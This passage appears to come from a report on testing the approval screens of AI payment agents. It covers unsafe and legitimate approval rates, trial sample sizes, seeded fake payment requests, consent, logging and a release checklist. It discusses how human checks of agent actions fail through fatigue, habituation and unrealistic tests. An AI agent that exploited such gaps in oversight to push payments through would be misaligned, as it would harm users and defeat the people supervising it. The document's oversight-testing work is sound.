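Insurance and the schedule could work together as Interface describes for self-driving cars, where the insurer compensates the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. After the roof fraud, the insurer would refund the user's $18,000 and then use the schedule to decide whether to claim it from the provider. If the agent's screen had shown that everything looked good, the insurer would have a strong claim. If the screen had highlighted the new account, the insurer would bear much of the loss and have reason to ask why the user approved the payment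 anyway.

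## Testing whether the warnings work

If users are to bear losses in proportion to how many people catch an error on a given screen, that share has to be measured. A provider can't calculate it from ordinary approval records. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, 20 of them unwanted. A perfectly careful user refuses those 20 and approves the other 980. A careless user might also approve 980, but refuse three unwanted payments and 17 harmless ones. Both users have a 98% approval rate, even though the careless user approved 17 of the 20 unwanted payments.

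*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may also reflect fatigue rather than preference. In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. In all, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. An auditor with only the log would have been misled into thinking that users wanted nearly everything the agent did.

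### Why both approval rates matter

A low unsafe approval rate is good only if people still approve harmless actions. In this invented example, three screens each handle 1,000 transfers, 20 of them harmful.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Harmful transfers approved | Harmless transfers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 25% | 95% | 5 | 49 |
| Alarming | 5% | 40% | 1 | 588 |
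| So alarming that everyone refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 | 980 |

The last screen has a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0, but its legitimate approval rate is also 0. This is why Hossain and colleagues and Yan both report the two rates together. As a quick check, subtracting the unsafe rate from the legitimate one gives 70 points for the clear screen, 35 for the alarming one and 0 for the last. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would also score about 0.

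The screen with the better score can still be the worse choice, depending on how much money is at stake. The alarming screen stops four more harmful transfers than the clear one but causes 539 more needless refusals. For $18,000 transfers, the alarming screen is worthwhile if each needless refusal costs less than about $134. For $40 orders, the limit is 30 cents.

### Start with a laboratory trial

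The provider should first compare the new screen with the one it would replace by randomly assigning each participant to one of them. Each participant should judge a mix of harmless and harmful proposals, with several kinds of harm, such as a changed account number, an inflated total and an unwanted renewal. Before the trial, the provider should write down how many people it will test, which results it will compare and how large a drop in approvals of harmless proposals it would accept. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on people who check AI decisions, similarly calls for a test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and tolerances.

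A laboratory trial usually has to make harmful proposals far more common than they are in real life. If only 2% were harmful, a participant would have to judge about 300 proposals to see six harmful ones, which would take nearly three hours at 33 seconds each. But people miss more errors when errors are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that making people wait before answering has failed to remove this effect, and that studies of adding a second person have had mixed results. A laboratory trial is therefore better for comparing two screens than for predicting how many errors people will catch at home.

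### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a provider wants to detect a difference as large as the one between Hossain and colleagues' chronological log and ledger, 32.5% against 24.2% unsafe approvals. The provider accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of independent decisions needed for each design is

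*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two unsafe approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.2194 + 0.1834) ÷ 0.00689 ≈ 460.

Hossain and colleagues had only 120 unsafe decisions per design, and these weren't independent, because each person made six. A careless person tends to be careless repeatedly, so six answers from one person reveal less than one answer from each of six people. The usual adjustment multiplies *n* by

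1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.2, which a provider should check in a small pilot.

| Harmful proposals per person | Multiplier | Decisions per design | People per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 460 | 460 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 920 | 154 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 1,472 | 123 |
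| 30 | 6.8 | 3,128 | 105 |

Having each person make more decisions soon stops helping, because the trial needs at least 92 people per design however many decisions each person makes. Hossain and colleagues had 20, so on these assumptions they had about a one in six chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Measuring the legitimate approval rate can require an even larger trial. If the true rate is 87% for both screens, showing that the new one lowers it by no more than five points takes about 710 independent decisions per design. With six harmless proposals per person and the same *ρ*, that is 237 people per design. A provider needs such a test before it can claim that its safer screen leaves ordinary payments unaffected.

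### When participants risk nothing of their own

People may behave differently when they are protecting someone else's imaginary money. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 67 customers of one bank. Some logged in to their own accounts, while others played the role of a doctor and used an account the researchers had created. Over three successive logins, the researchers first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, then removed the personal picture that the bank normally displayed, and finally replaced the password page with a full-page warning.

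Among the people whose responses the researchers could verify, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) entered the password despite the warning page. Only 8 of 22 people using their own accounts (36%) did so. Telling some role-players that their character cared about security didn't help, since 12 of those 17 still entered the password.

The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 52 percentage points. The difference could easily be due to chance if the comparison includes only the role-players who had no security instructions, of whom 10 of 18 went ahead.

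Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the study made even people using their own accounts look more careless than they were. Participants sat in a university classroom with a list of banking tasks, so refusing to log in meant failing the task. Patrick suggests hiding the security decision inside another job, such as preparing an investment plan that happens to require a bank login. A provider could ask participants to plan a house move with an agent, with payment confirmations appearing during the planning.

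Participants in most of the agent studies, including Anthropic's 1,053 testers, had nothing of their own at risk. They probably approved unsafe actions more often than people protecting their own savings would, but nobody knows by how much, so a provider shouldn't lower the measured rates by a standard amount. Comparisons between screens are more reliable because everyone faces the same artificial conditions. Schechter and colleagues also consider role-playing useful for such comparisons.

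Role-players also lose nothing by refusing a legitimate payment, so the legitimate approval rate is doubtful too. The provider could improve the test by giving each participant $20 to keep, minus $5 for each harmful proposal they approve and $1 for each wanted one they refuse. That still isn't the same as risking $18,000, so the provider also needs to test real users.

### Seeded test prompts

A seeded test prompt is a harmless prompt that looks dangerous and appears among a user's real ones. The action it describes never runs. Anthropic used this method when it replaced the text of one prompt in each tester's session. The same method could be used to test a payment agent's warnings.

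1. The software creates a false request, such as a payment to the user's builder at a new account, and marks it so that the payment service will reject it whatever the user answers.
2. The request appears on the normal screen for its severity level.
3. The software records the answer and the time taken.
4. The user immediately sees that it was a test, that no money has moved and which detail should have raised suspicion.

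Users have to get the explanation after refusing as well as after approving. Otherwise, a user who spotted the new account might phone the builder and accuse him of fraud.

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these test images. But 51 screeners who examined a sample rated 34% of the images as visibly artificial or showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the images because they were easy to recognise as tests. A test payment of $50,000 to an unknown company would be just as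 obvious, so tests of payment warnings should use the user's own payees and ordinary amounts.

Tests also change the behaviour they measure. Becker and colleagues asked people to find a rare letter T among many Ls. People got better at finding the T in ordinary trials when the researchers added test trials that always contained one and showed them the answer afterwards. When people had to look for two different letters, they improved mostly at finding the one that appeared in more tests. If every payment test involves a changed account number, users may get better at spotting changed account numbers but not inflated totals.

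One test a year per household is probably enough. If a household sees 12 level 4 screens a year and 2% of them are unwanted, adding one test raises the share it should refuse to about 10%. That may make people more attentive, but it also means their results don't apply to users who never get tests.

Seeded tests measure only how often users approve unsafe actions. To estimate how often users refuse legitimate ones, the provider can ask a random sample of users the next day whether they had wanted the actions they approved or refused. It can also count refused payments that users then made themselves.

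### Repeat the test over weeks

To measure habituation, the provider should randomly assign users to receive their first test in different weeks, such as the first, fourth or twelfth. Everyone is then new to the tests, and the groups differ only in how many real prompts they have seen. Detecting a rise in unsafe approvals from 40% to 50% takes about 385 people in each group.

A twelve-week test would suit level 3 screens, but level 4 screens appear so rarely that testing them would take about a year. The provider also needs to count users who switch off confirmations or stop using the agent, because those who remain may be unusually patient.

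If people catch fewer errors over time, the first remedy to try is showing them fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and shows that sending that person 500 actions a day can be less safe than sending five. The paper didn't test this on people, but its result is consistent with the decline that Anthropic observed among its testers.

### Review losses and near misses

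Tests cover only the errors their designers thought of, so the provider should also investigate every serious loss and a sample of near misses, such as payments that a limit stopped or that users refused or cancelled during a delay. For each, the reviewer should find out whether a confirmation appeared, whether it showed the decisive fact and whether the user had time to examine it. Giving the roof payment screen a brighter red border, for example, won't help if the screen never mentioned the new account.

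A refusal is easier to interpret if the user can tap a reason, such as "wrong amount", "I didn't ask for this" or "not now". The ICO recommends recording why a person overrides an AI system's decision.

### Consent, debriefing and distrust

Schechter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers, without asking for consent, sent students phishing emails that seemed to come from friends. The emails drew responses from 72% of recipients, and many reported feeling angry and violated. A false payment request from the company that handles someone's money could cause at least as much resentment.

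Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose "authorized deception", in which people agree beforehand to being misled but don't learn the details until later. A provider could ask during setup:

> About once a year, we'd like to show you a fake payment request to check that our warnings work. No money can move. We'll tell you it was a test as soon as you answer it. May we do this?

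Telling users that some tests involve deception might make them more suspicious, but Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling students that psychologists sometimes deceive participants did not change the results. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, an ethics board can waive consent for a minimal-risk study that would be impracticable without the waiver. A provider can ask users for consent when they sign up, so it has little excuse for not doing so. It should report how many decline, since they may be more cautious than the rest.

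Schechter and colleagues followed the rule that researchers may deceive people only into thinking they are less secure than they are. This rule suits payment tests well. It allows a false alarm about a new account but not a false assurance that the bank has checked it.

Failing a test should carry no penalty. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a phishing experiment at a government ministry, employees received an explanation the next day and were assured that they would face no consequences if they had entered personal details. A payment provider should also promise not to use someone's test result against them in a refund dispute.

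The worst outcome would be for a user to approve a real fraud because they think it is another test. After each test, the provider should ask the user whether they suspected it was a test, and pause the programme if many users start treating real warnings as tests.

### What to log and when to redesign

The following record helps with testing and any later legal dispute. It will contain sensitive financial details, so the provider should restrict access and set a date for deleting it.

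| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Severity level, and the rule that set it | Finds rules that produce too many prompts |
| Exact text shown, with the screen version | Shows what the user could have known |
| Time from display to answer | Reveals approvals too fast for reading |
| Number of earlier prompts that day and that month, by level | Measures fatigue and habituation |
| Outcome: approved, refused, changed or expired | Supplies the approval rates |
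| Later events, such as a cancellation, complaint or loss | Separates wanted actions from unwanted ones |
| Whether it was a seeded test | Keeps tests out of the ordinary figures |

No study has established when a provider should redesign a confirmation. These thresholds are judgements for a household product.

| Figure | Redesign if |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate in seeded tests | It exceeds 40% at level 3 or 4 |
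| Legitimate approval rate | It falls more than five points below that of the previous design |
| Change over time | Unsafe approvals rise by ten points or more between the first and last test groups |
| Number of prompts | The average household sees more than one level 4 screen a month or two level 3 screens a week |
| Speed | A quarter of level 3 approvals come within two seconds of the button becoming available |
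| Causes | One rule produces more than a third of level 4 prompts |
| Missing prompts | Even one level 4 action runs without a confirmation |

Small samples can mislead. If people approve 30 of 100 seeded tests, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%, so its upper end is just below the 40% threshold. With only 20 tests, the same 30% approval rate would give an interval of about 10% to 50%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is below the threshold.

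### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a design

Reject the design if the answer to any of these questions is no.

1. Do level 3 and 4 actions wait for approval, with silence or a closed window counting as refusal?
2. Does the payment service refuse any payment without a valid approval for that exact payee and amount?
3. Do the amount, recipient and full commitment come from the payment request or contract, not from the agent's summary?
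4. Does the software grade related payments by their running total?
5. Does every level 4 action have a limit, a delay or a second approver as well as a confirmation?
6. Does the screen show the user's original request, and any known warning sign, without scrolling or clicking?
7. Has a trial with enough people measured both approval rates against the existing design?

If all seven answers are yes, a limited release with low spending caps is acceptable. A full release also requires a yes to each of these questions.

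8. In seeded tests with real users, is the whole 95% interval for the unsafe approval rate below 40%?
9. Has the legitimate approval rate stayed within the margin that the provider set in advance?
10. Do people still catch errors after 12 weeks of level 3 prompts, and is a year-long test of level 4 under way?
11. Are prompts rare enough to stay within the limits above?
12. Did users agree to the tests, and do they get an immediate explanation?
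13. Does a named person review losses and near misses, with the authority to withdraw the design?
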